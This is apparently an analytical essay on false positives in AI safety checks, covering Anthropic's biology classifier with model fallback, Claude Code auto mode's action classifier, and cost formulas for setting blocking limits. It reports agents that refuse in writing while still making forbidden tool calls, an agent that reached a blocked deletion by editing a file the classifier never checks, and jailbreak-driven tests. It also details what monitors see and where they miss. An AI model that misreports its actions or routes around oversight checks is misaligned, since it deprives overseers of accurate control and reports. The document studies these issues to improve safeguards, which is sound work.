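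The 85% drop is in all fallbacks, not just false positives, so part of it could come from the classifier missing more harmful requests. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but didn't publish a miss rate with the announcement. The figure also covers only biology. If biology had caused half of all fallbacks, for example, the total would have dropped by about 43%. Fable 5.1 brought further changes to the safety interventions on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

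### Was the broad block justified?

Anthropic gives two main reasons for accepting so many false positives. The first is that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and harmful requests can look like research. Developing the blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, involved isolating toxic components of snake venom. The second is that without a broad classifier, the company would have had to hold the model back for weeks or months while it built a narrower one.

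If Anthropic had delayed Fable 5, Opus 4.8 would have been its best generally available model. A biologist whose question went to Opus 4.8 therefore lost very little compared with a delay, while users in other fields gained a stronger model.

But the argument doesn't cover all of the users' complaints. Hiding a safeguard didn't make the launch earlier for the people it affected, and it kept them from choosing another tool. A conversation that touches on biology once and then turns to statistics also stays on the weaker model, though the statistics pose no biological risk. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some users found the guardrails too strict for coding, cybersecurity, some biology and AI development itself. Much of that is everyday professional work, and the case for blocking it depends on how much a more precise classifier would let through. Anthropic hasn't given outsiders the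 figures to judge that.

### Under 5% of sessions or 0.05% of queries

Secondary reports about Fable 5 give fallback rates that differ by a factor of 100. Both numbers come from Anthropic, but they measure different things.

The higher figure is for Fable 5. Anthropic says in the launch post that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that more than 95% of sessions in its early data involved no fallback. The figure counts each session once, however many flags it contains, and includes both correct and false flags from every category of safeguard.

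The lower figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifiers on its live traffic as a "shadow deployment", in which a system scores real traffic without acting on it. The classifiers would have refused 0.05% of queries. They targeted only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and this figure doesn't separate correct flags from false ones either.

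Part of the gap comes from counting sessions rather than queries. If a session has 20 queries and each has an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 1% of sessions will contain a flag. Reaching 5% of sessions would take a rate of about 0.26% per query, five times as high, which is plausible for safeguards as broad as Fable 5's. The Executive Brief's headline, *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, applies the session rate to greetings, which Anthropic's figure doesn't measure.

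The 0.05% is also a smaller improvement than it appears. The paper compares it with the 0.38% increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues found, about 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured a version of the older design themselves, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Two of their intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%, less than the final system. The final system clearly improved computing overhead, which fell to 3.5% of the older design's, and resistance to attack. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

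### Who gets the false alarms

The average block rate over all traffic is a poor guide for chemists, whose queries are blocked much more often. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on harmless exam questions. The false-positive rate was 1.50% on general chemistry questions from the MMLU benchmark and 26.05% on graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA. On 1,000 real chat queries about chemistry, the model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase they caused on ordinary traffic.

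The researchers thought the classifier was too weak to handle advanced chemistry questions, since larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on them while stopping the same share of attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, which needed less computing power than separate classifiers, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than they did when it was used alone.

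At launch, Fable 5 had the same problem on a larger scale, partly because Anthropic chose to block so much. Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once counting every refusal as a failure. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives the results.

| Test | With fallback | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (general work) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
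| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

Turning off fallback would lower the score by about 0.2 points on general work. On graduate science it would lower the score by 37.6 points, which means that Fable 5 refused more than a third of the questions and Opus 4.8 then answered them correctly. These scores predate the August update, so the gap may be smaller now. They also show that fallback can recover many of the points lost to refusals when the weaker model is good at the task.

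Benchmark scores are easier to interpret if they are measured with safeguards on. Anthropic's current product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives results with safeguards on unless otherwise noted. A buyer in a field that the safeguards flag still needs to know which model gave the answers.

### The replies missing from RAIL Guard's results

A provider's intervention can also distort a study of someone else's guardrail. Verma and colleagues expected 4,800 replies in their content experiment but excluded 524 of them (10.9%). They attribute the exclusions to the provider's filtering of GPT-5.2 and, in a small number of cases, to the length limit.

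The paper's failure rates and counts imply that GPT-5.2 accounted for about 500 of the 524 missing replies. It failed to give a usable reply to about 42% of its prompts, including nearly all of the 400 on programming and customer support and about half of the 200 on education. A shop that used GPT-5.2 for customer support under those conditions would have had almost no replies to rewrite.

There is reason to doubt that a content filter was responsible. GPT-5.2 seems to have returned all 600 of its replies on healthcare, finance and law. It would be very strange for a filter to block no healthcare prompts but nearly every customer-support prompt, even though 60% of the prompts were benign. A fault in the test software or the limit of 1,024 tokens per reply could also produce empty output. The raw API responses should record why each reply stopped, so publishing them could settle the question.

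Missing replies reduce usefulness, whatever the cause. If each is graded 1 out of 5, the lowest grade, it loses 79% of its usefulness compared with the 4.70 that the failing replies averaged before any rewriting. Missing replies made up 10.9% of all 4,800, so the overall loss is 10.9% × 79%, or about 8.6%. That is roughly four times the 2.2% lost to server-side rewriting over all traffic.

### Access for verified users

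Sometimes the text of a request can't show whether it is legitimate. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may both ask how to grow the same virus. Retraining the classifier won't help if the two requests are identical, but knowing who is asking might.

Anthropic therefore runs two programmes for customers whose work its classifiers keep stopping. The Cyber Verification Program is for people with a legitimate defensive purpose. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives organisations that do life sciences research access to Claude models, including Mythos, with more permissive biology safeguards. The company's ordinary safeguards also use signals about how much it trusts an account.

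Applicants for verification must wait for a decision, and approval may not cover the newest model. Opus 5.5 isn't available in the cyber programme, though organisations that already used Opus 4.8 through it can use Opus 5 with fewer restrictions. A security team may have to choose between a stronger model that often falls back to another model and an older one that does the work. A biology student or a shop whose customer attached the wrong article has no research organisation to apply through.

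### Working out the expected loss

A deployer can estimate what provider flags will cost from three numbers:

expected loss per task = flag rate × quality gap × turns affected

The flag rate here is the share of legitimate tasks that are flagged. The quality gap is the share of a turn's value that the user loses when the weaker model handles it. The turns affected run from the flag to the end of the task, because the conversation stays on the weaker model.

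Suppose an agent's tasks take 40 turns each, and the provider flags 5% of tasks, on average halfway through, and switches them to a weaker model. If the weaker model's turns are worth 10% less, the average loss is 0.05 × 0.10 × 20 = 0.1 turns per task, or 0.25% of the work. If the provider stops flagged tasks instead of switching models, the loss is 2.5%, or 5% if a half-finished task is worth nothing.

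Longer tasks are affected more, even if the risk per turn stays the same. The next table assumes an independent 0.05% chance of a flag on each turn and the same 10% gap. Real flags cluster in certain tasks, so these figures probably overstate how many tasks are flagged.

| Turns per task | Tasks flagged | Turns on the weaker model | Work lost with fallback | Tasks cut short without fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
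| 1 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| 40 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 400 | 18.1% | 9.4% | 0.9% | 18.1% |

In a 400-turn task, the weaker model handles 9.4% of the turns, although the classifier would flag only 0.05% of them. Nearly all of the turns it handles are there because the task stays on the weaker model after a flag. A developer can reduce this share by giving reading that is likely to be flagged to a subagent, since only the flagged subagent changes model. The subagent must then return a summary without the flagged text, or the main agent may be flagged too.

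The quality gap is the hardest of the three to estimate. On Artificial Analysis's index of ten tests, Fable 5 scored about 3.5% higher than Opus 4.8, with about 8% of its tasks falling back. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* also reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of the whole test, a rate about 30% lower. With a 30% gap, the loss on 400-turn tasks would be about 2.8%.

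Even those agent results are only a rough guide. When Opus 4.8 took over during a task, the pass rate was 17.6%, but these were largely science tasks and may differ in difficulty from the rest. The figures are also inconsistent, because if 35% of tasks fell back to Opus 4.8, as the evaluators reported, the combined pass rate should be about 21.0%, and the published rate is 22.0%. A team that can run both models on its own tasks will get a better estimate.

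For the kettle shop, the gap is probably close to zero, because a slightly weaker model can still look up an order and refund 40 euros. Its main risk is a request sent without the fallback setting. The shop can test for this by feeding its software a simulated refusal at each step and checking that the refund still goes through exactly once.

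## Setting a false-positive rate that users will accept

A simulated refusal tests whether the shop's software handles a false alarm, but the shop also has to decide how many false alarms it can tolerate. Verma and colleagues report false-positive rates of 1.7% to 2.2% for the guardrails in their agent experiment and call them "acceptably low for production deployment", but they give no criterion for that judgment. Whether 2.2% is low depends on how many calls a task needs, what the agent does after a block, how often calls are actually harmful, and how serious each kind of mistake is.

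### Per call, per task and per session

Each scenario in that experiment turns on one decision about a tool call, so the 2.2% is close to a rate per call. An agent with a longer task has to pass the check many times. If f is the chance that the check wrongly blocks a legitimate call, and errors on different calls are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in a task with T calls is

1 − (1 − f)^T

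| Checked calls per task | f = 2.2% | f = 0.4% | f = 0.07% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0.07% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 20% | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| 30 | 49% | 11% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 89% | 33% | 6.8% |

With a false-positive rate of 2.2% per call, a check that judged all three calls in a kettle refund would wrongly block at least one of them in about one refund in 15. In a programming task with 30 checked calls, it would wrongly block at least one about half the time.

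Like the provider's flags, wrong blocks tend to cluster in certain tasks, so the formula probably overstates how many tasks they touch.

The 0.07% in the table depends heavily on the choice of denominator. It comes from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a check on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Most of the agent's actions run inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to files and no network. A second model reviews only the actions that would leave the sandbox. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. That is about 1% of reviewed actions and 0.07% of all actions. Some denials were presumably correct, so the false-positive rate is probably lower on either count.

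Either figure works in the formula if T counts the same thing the rate is measured over. A team that multiplied the 0.07% by the number of reviewed actions would underestimate its false alarms by a factor of 14.

Some papers count whole runs instead. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts a safe run as one false positive if the guardrail intervenes at any step. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors (programs that test recorded runs against fixed rules) that fire on 29.3% of benign runs. If those runs had 20 calls each, that would correspond to about 1.7% per call, which is lower than 2.2%.

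*Agent-Sentry* (2026) also counts runs, defining the false-positive rate as 100 minus the percentage of benign runs that its checks allow. This treats a run as lost after any false alarm, so the figures can't show whether the agent would have recovered.

### What recovery changes

The loss formula for action checks carries over to tasks with many calls. If the agent gets past a share r of wrong blocks, the expected number that it doesn't get past is

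T × f × (1 − r)

With 30 calls per task and r at 50%, a false-positive rate of 2.2% gives an average of 0.33 false blocks per task that are each enough to lose the task. A rate of 0.4% gives 0.06. When this average is small, it roughly equals the share of tasks lost. At 0.33, the share lost is about 28%, because some tasks meet two such blocks.

Published recovery rates are rare. In OpenAI's snapshot, the agent continued by a safer route after 4 of the 7 denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Trębacz and colleagues report that the agent recovers from more than half of denials in general. But those figures include correct denials, which often leave a safer route that may not exist after a wrong one. For example, if a customer needs a refund to a new card, the agent has nothing safer to propose.

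Systems also limit how many times an agent may try. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, when the guardrail blocks a proposed action, it gives the agent feedback and the agent tries again from the same screen. If no proposal passes within a fixed number of attempts, the task fails.

How often false alarms use up such a budget depends on whether the check repeats its mistakes. Suppose it wrongly blocks 0.4% of calls and the agent gets three attempts. If the errors were independent, three wrong blocks in a row would occur about once in 16 million calls. But a check that wrongly blocks a call will often block a reworded version too. If it wrongly blocks half of the retries, three wrong blocks in a row occur about once in 1,000 calls, and a task with 100 calls has nearly a 10% chance of ending because all three attempts at a call were wrongly blocked.

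### Why most blocks can be wrong

People who review blocked calls see the share of blocks that were mistakes, which differs from the false-positive rate because it also depends on how often harmful calls occur. The next table assumes 100,000 calls and a check that stops 83% of harmful calls and 0.4% of legitimate ones. Anthropic published these rates for auto mode, the permission system in its coding agent Claude Code.

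| Harmful calls | Harmful calls blocked | Legitimate calls blocked | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 98% |

If one call in 1,000 is harmful, about five blocks in six are false alarms. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half of the blocks to be correct.

The check still has some value, since one of the 83 harmful calls might have deleted the shop's order records. But an employee who overturns five blocks for every one she confirms will probably start overturning them without reviewing them.

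The shop can't use a benchmark to estimate what share of its agent's calls are harmful. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents deliberately vague instructions for running and deploying software, such as to remove "the old one" when several items matched. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where the agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. With so many harmful actions, even a check with a 2.2% false-positive rate would be right nearly every time it blocked one. On ordinary refund requests, where harmful calls are rare, most of the same check's blocks would be wrong.

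### Deriving the blocking threshold from costs

Many checks produce a score, and the deployer chooses how high it must be before the check blocks. Suppose the score is an accurate probability p that the call is harmful. Let B be the cost of a wrong block and M the cost of a missed harm. Blocking is cheaper on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × B, which means when

p > B / (B + M)

A wrongly blocked refund might cost the shop 5 euros of staff time, while a wrongly paid one costs 40 euros. The shop should then block a refund when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 5/45, or 11%. Eight out of nine blocks right at that threshold would be mistakes, but blocking would cost no more on average than paying. If the agent could also delete order records, and a wrong deletion cost 50,000 euros, the threshold for that tool would be 0.01%. Any single threshold for both tools will be much too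 strict for refunds or much too lax for deletions. Anthropic used the same reasoning when it blocked biology questions so broadly at the launch of Fable 5.

B is lower when the agent can recover from a block. Suppose a block costs 10 cents in delay and computing when the agent recovers and 5 euros when it doesn't. If the agent recovers half the time, the average cost is 2.55 euros and the threshold for refunds drops to 6%. A check can therefore be stricter when the agent recovers more often.

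A model's score is rarely an accurate probability, but the shop can set a threshold without treating it as one. It can run the check on labelled past calls, count the false alarms and missed harmful calls at each possible threshold, and choose the threshold where the total cost of these errors is lowest. The labelled set must contain harmful calls in realistic proportion, or the shop must reweight them.

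Whether a check is worth having also depends on how bad a missed harm is compared with a wrong block. At the rates in the table and with one harmful call in 1,000, a missed harm must be at least 4.8 times as bad to justify the check's false alarms, before counting running costs. In *The Tax on the Happy Path*, Meiklejohn (2026) explains that he removed a gate from a software project because the burden of passing it came to outweigh the benefit of the failures it caught. He also asks whether the other checks would have caught the same failures. If they would, the gate prevents nothing, however high its detection rate.

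### What happens when checks add up

If several checks judge the same call and any of them can block it, their false alarms accumulate. With independent errors, the combined rate is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

The combined false-positive rate of several checks is at least the highest single rate and at most the sum of all the rates. It will be near the lower end if the checks tend to wrongly flag the same calls.

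Bhavsar warns in *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide from the software company Splunk, that five guards with "90% accuracy" will together block 41% of legitimate traffic. That figure is 1 − 0.9⁵, which is correct if each guard has a false-positive rate of 10%. But accuracy is the share of correct decisions across harmful and legitimate items together, so a guard with 90% accuracy may have a different false-positive rate.

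If 100 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a guard that allows everything has 90% accuracy because it is right about the 900 legitimate requests. Five such guards in a row would block nothing. A guard that stops all 100 harmful requests and 100 of the legitimate ones also has 90% accuracy, but its false-positive rate is 11%, and five of those with independent errors would block 45% of legitimate requests. When harm is rare, accuracy is a misleading basis for choosing a guardrail because it can favor having no check. With one harmful call in 1,000, the check in the earlier table is right 99.6% of the time, while having no check is right 99.9% of the time.

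Bhavsar's guide recommends keeping the cumulative false-positive rate below 2%, which leaves 0.4% for each of five independent checks. The guide is mostly about requests and replies, and 2% may be tolerable for a single chat message. But if an agent makes 30 calls per task, a 2% rate on each call would wrongly block at least one call in 45% of tasks.

Checks can also reduce false alarms if they work in sequence and a call stops only when both object. Auto mode uses this arrangement.

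### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code used to ask its users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests and that people who tired of them could turn off all checks. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, approves or blocks each action instead. The performance figures here are Anthropic's own.

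Many actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode sorts them into three tiers:

1. Reading and searching files changes nothing, so the agent can do it freely. It can also take actions that the user has permitted with a narrow rule. Auto mode sets aside rules that would permit almost anything, such as running any Python script.
2. The agent can edit files inside the project folder without a check, because the user can review those edits in the version history.
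3. The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere.

The first two tiers keep T small. They can't cause false alarms, but they can't stop a harmful action either.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier's decision, and withholds the results of tool calls because an attacker might plant instructions in them. In Anthropic's tests, adding both the explanations and the results made the classifier worse at detecting actions that went too far. Showing it only the tool calls made it block actions that users had plainly asked for. A drawback of the design is that the classifier can't look up facts. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent proposes job abc123, the classifier can't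 determine whether the agent found that ID or invented it.

The classifier has more than twenty rules for what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or sending internal data outside. By default, it trusts only the working folder and the online copies configured for the current project, according to Anthropic's configuration guide, so it blocks routine uploads to a company's other repositories until someone lists them as trusted. A new customer may therefore see many more false alarms than the published rate suggests, but could remove most of them in an afternoon by listing those repositories as trusted.

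The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions. The "overeager" set contains real cases in which the agent, while trying to help, went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | Legitimate calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
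|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the false alarms, but it also releases about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage had stopped. If one call in 1,000 is harmful, the second stage prevents about 8,100 wrong blocks per 100,000 calls and lets through about 10 more harmful actions. At that rate, the first stage alone would be the better choice only if a missed harm were more than about 780 times as bad as a wrong block. That seems unlikely for a coding agent that works on test files, but quite possible for one that can delete a company's production database. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on such systems.

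If the calls are independent, the false-positive rate is fairly precise, with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. The 17% figure, which corresponds to 9 of 52 cases, is much less precise, with an interval of about 8% to 30%. No whole number of cases out of 52 gives 6.6%, so that figure may be an average over repeated runs. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include those that skip the classifier. If they do, the false-positive rate per checked call is higher than 0.4%.

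When the classifier blocks an action, the system tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer method without trying to get around the decision. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent is running unattended and the system can't ask, the process ends. Anthropic argues that this makes false positives "survivable", since each one usually leads to just one retry. It hasn't published how often agents recover from false positives, which is needed to test that claim.

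Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4% per call, false positives alone would cause a block in about 10% of sessions with 25 checked calls. Someone would have to read the blocked actions to find out how many were harmful.

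### Would people do better?

People who have to approve every action may stop paying attention. By August 2026, Claude Code's users were approving 97% of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

In a more informative experiment, commissioned by Anthropic, a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. They rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only 6 that auto mode allowed.

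The testers' rejection rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is approval fatigue, in which people who have seen dozens of harmless requests approve the next one by habit.

The testers' own code wasn't at risk, so they were probably less careful than they would be at work. The experiment also measured only missed harm, not how often people or the classifier would reject a safe command, so it can't establish that auto mode is better on both counts.

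Data from real use shows the same pattern, though the comparison was less controlled. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety monitoring had already flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

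Fatigue also leads people to turn checks off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests disabled. Nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that permits some shell commands, and most of those rules would let any code run. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among Codex users at OpenAI, where a sizable minority allowed every command that begins with "python".

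False alarms can reduce safety as well as useful work, because they can lead users to switch a check off. If a check stops 90% of harmful calls but half of its users switch it off, it stops 45% of harmful calls overall. A check that stops only 60% does better if everyone leaves it on.

Anthropic also reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, auto mode users submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Those users chose auto mode, and people who produce a lot of code have the most reason to choose it, so some of the difference may have existed already. Randomly assigning the mode would remove that problem, but the comparison would still be with approving actions by hand. It wouldn't show whether the classifier reduces output compared with an agent that runs unchecked.

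### An independent stress test

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous. In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues tested such cases in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Some requests named one target ("cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a"), while others gave only a range of ticket numbers. For each request, they fixed in advance which targets the user had authorised.

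The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something.

| Actions | Safe actions blocked | Harmful actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 22 of 111 (19.8%) | 115 of 142 (81.0%) |
| 160 judged by the classifier | 22 of 69 (31.9%) | 64 of 91 (70.3%) |
| 93 file edits that skip it | 0 of 42 | 51 of 51 |

The false-positive rate is about 50 times Anthropic's 0.4%, and the rate of missed harm is almost five times its 17%. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the different workload, not to an error in Anthropic's measurement. In their test, 56% of actions were harmful, and the right and wrong targets had nearly identical names, which is uncommon in ordinary programming.

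The two teams also seem to define a false alarm differently. In an example from Anthropic's engineering post, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. Anthropic wants the classifier to block this because the agent guessed. In the stress test, the action would count as safe if the guess was right. Some of the 22 false positives may therefore be blocks that Anthropic would call correct.

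The count also includes retries. When auto mode blocked a legitimate command, the agent sometimes tried again, and each new block counted as another false positive. Tasks that involved restarting services produced 13 of the 22 false positives. The paper gives the false-positive rate for those tasks as 29.5%, which is 13 out of all 44 actions, including harmful ones. Out of the 40 safe actions alone, the rate is 32.5%.

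The classifier was much stricter with requests about live systems. It blocked 34.8% of safe actions on those systems, compared with 9.2% on development systems, but it still missed 74.7% of harmful actions, compared with 88.1% on development systems. Stricter blocking makes sense where mistakes do more harm, but most of the added strictness here fell on safe actions. This is probably because the classifier has no information about which targets belong to the user and reacts to signs of danger such as the word "prod".

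Even so, auto mode didn't reduce the number of tasks the agent finished safely. The agent safely finished 42 tasks (32.8%) with auto mode and 38 (29.7%) with all permission checks off. Each request ran once per setting, so the difference of four tasks could be chance. The count also combines two effects of blocking, which can prevent harm but can also keep a task from being finished.

The file edits show a problem with counting recoveries. When the usual command for deleting a stored file wasn't available, the agent often edited the list of stored files directly. That list was in the project folder, so the edit fell into the second tier and no classifier checked it. The agent was taking the easiest route left, as agents also do after a wrong block, and wasn't trying to evade the check. A log would show such a detour as a successful recovery even when the original block was correct.

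The test measured auto mode as it was in April. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, including whether a repository is public and whether the user has unsaved work. Anthropic also hardened the classifier after the safety company Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic cases, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The August announcement gives no new false-positive rate, so it isn't clear how many more safe actions the hardened classifier blocks.

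### Working out a limit

The shop can set its own limit by turning the recovery formula around. If it will accept losing a share L of its tasks to false alarms, the highest tolerable false-positive rate per call is

f = L / (T × (1 − r))

The next table uses the shop's margin of 2 points for L.

| Checked calls per task | No recovery | Agent recovers from half | Agent recovers from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
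| 1 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.67% | 1.3% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 0.20% | 0.40% | 2.0% |
| 30 | 0.07% | 0.13% | 0.67% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.20% |

The shop should estimate T, the number of checked calls per task, from logs of legitimate tasks. If it checks refunds but lets the agent search and read freely, T is about 1. The 2.2% false-positive rate that Verma and colleagues report would then be acceptable as long as the agent recovers from at least one wrong block in ten. For a coding agent with 30 checked calls per task, the same rate would be far too high even with 90% recovery. If task length varies a lot, the shop should also calculate the loss for its longest tasks, because the average understates it.

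The shop needs a trial run to measure how often the agent recovers from a wrongly blocked call. In a test environment, it can block a random sample of legitimate calls and count how many tasks the agent still finishes by a permitted route. Until it has that number, it should assume the agent never recovers.

A false block takes time even when the work recovers, and users may lose patience even if they lose no work. The shop can therefore set a second limit on the share of sessions with any false alarm. If it accepts false alarms in one session in ten, and a session has 30 checked calls, the false-positive rate per call must stay below about 0.35%. The stricter of the two limits applies.

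The threshold B / (B + M) accounts for harm. The shop computes it for each tool, runs the check on labelled past calls at that threshold, and compares the resulting false-positive rate with the limit. A strict check on a dangerous tool can stay within the limit if tasks rarely need the tool, because T is then far below 1.

If a dangerous tool is also used often, a threshold set by weighing harm against lost work may block more work than users will accept. Loosening it would let through harm that outweighs the work saved. It is better to reduce the number of checks or the work lost to each block, for example by giving the agent a narrower version of the tool that needs no check or by improving the message it gets after a block.

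Confirming a low false-positive rate takes a lot of data. If a check wrongly blocks none of n legitimate calls, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Confirming a limit of 4% therefore takes 75 calls, and confirming a limit of 0.13% takes about 2,250. Both numbers rise if the test produces even one false alarm.

The limit also needs revising when the agent changes. If a new model takes on tasks with 100 checked calls instead of 30, the tolerable false-positive rate per call drops by 70%, so a check that was good enough before the upgrade may no longer be.

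## Choosing and combining checks for a deployment

A guardrail can stay within its false-positive limit because it rarely stops anything. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) ran a small agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes with planted attacks, first without a guardrail and then with each of two action checks.

| Action check | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
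| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Lenient | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The lenient check seems to reduce useful work very little, but its effect on attacks could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The strict check stopped nearly every attack but reduced useful work by more than a quarter. Some of that loss brought no security benefit. On the office tasks, completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%, although no attack succeeded there even without a guardrail.

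A guardrail that preserves more useful work is therefore a better choice only if it stops the same harm. The shop needs to find out whether a text check can stop the harm that an action check would.

### Refusing in words while making the call

A text check could replace an action check if an agent's words were a reliable guide to its tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested this with six models in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, hiring, law and IT infrastructure. The agents had simulated tools that returned sensitive records. In each field, seven requests were for something forbidden and two were for permitted data. Five of the seven forbidden requests used a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's training.

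Every request ran with three system prompts: a neutral one, one instructing the model to verify that it was authorised, and one encouraging it to use its tools. Every request also ran without monitoring, with silent monitoring, and with enforcement, which blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. Including repeats and a second wording of each request, there were 17,420 runs.

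Fixed rules determined which calls were forbidden. The researchers counted a "GAP" when the agent attempted a forbidden call but its final message contained a refusal and none of the planted personal data. With the prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79.3%. The rate was 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 34% and 53% for the other four models. With the safety prompt, the rates ranged from 1% to 31%, and 219 GAP cases remained.

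These counts probably overstate the problem, because they pool runs with and without enforcement. If enforcement blocks a call and the agent accurately reports that it cannot access the records, the report still matches the pattern for a refusal. GPT-5.2 attempted forbidden calls in 84% of its runs with the tool-encouraging prompt, which would be about 210 of the 252 runs with enforcement. Accurate reports of a block could in principle explain nearly all of its 211 cases. But they can't explain the pattern in runs without enforcement, where an exploratory keyword analysis found that 432 of GPT-5.2's 900 unsafe runs combined a forbidden call with a refusal or disclaimer.

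A check on the final message would come too late anyway. The shop's agent could issue a refund and then write that it can't issue one, and a text check would pass that reply.

With the neutral prompt, enforcement reduced the share of runs that leaked personal data into the reply by between 6 percentage points (Claude) and 31 (GLM-4.7). It had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, although the test could have missed an effect smaller than 10 to 13 points. The design also left little room for deterrence, because a model had no sign of enforcement until the system denied a call, and by then the run already counted as unsafe. Still, the shop has no reason to expect that after a month with a check, the agent would behave safely without it.

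In its reasoning during one run, Claude identified a jailbreak and rejected the role it was supposed to play. It requested four production secrets anyway, on the grounds that the tools' access controls would decide whether the user had permission. Enforcement blocked the requests, but without it the tools would have returned the secrets.

### Why RAIL Guard found almost no gap

Verma and colleagues looked for the same mismatch and found one case in 1,600 runs without a guardrail, which they report as 0.1%. In that case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in writing to make a system's password file readable by everyone, but still called the tool with a slightly stricter setting that was also unsafe.

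That 0.1% is a share of all runs, so it can't be compared with the 79.3%, which is a share of refusals. Cartagena and Teixeira's rates as a share of all runs with a neutral prompt ranged from 2% for Claude to 21% for GPT-5.2, still far above 0.1%. Verma and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more consistent, that their scenarios drew a clearer line between safe and unsafe, and that their definition was stricter because it required the refusal and the call to occur together.

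Newer models can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies. The scenarios probably matter more. GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 69% of the neutral GAP runs, many of which used jailbreaks, while its unsafe-execution rate in the RAIL Guard test was 8.0%.

A low rate doesn't make text a safe guide either. In both studies, most harmful calls came with no refusal. For example, an agent can issue a refund to a stranger and describe it as routine, so its text matches its action.

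### How a content classifier handles actions

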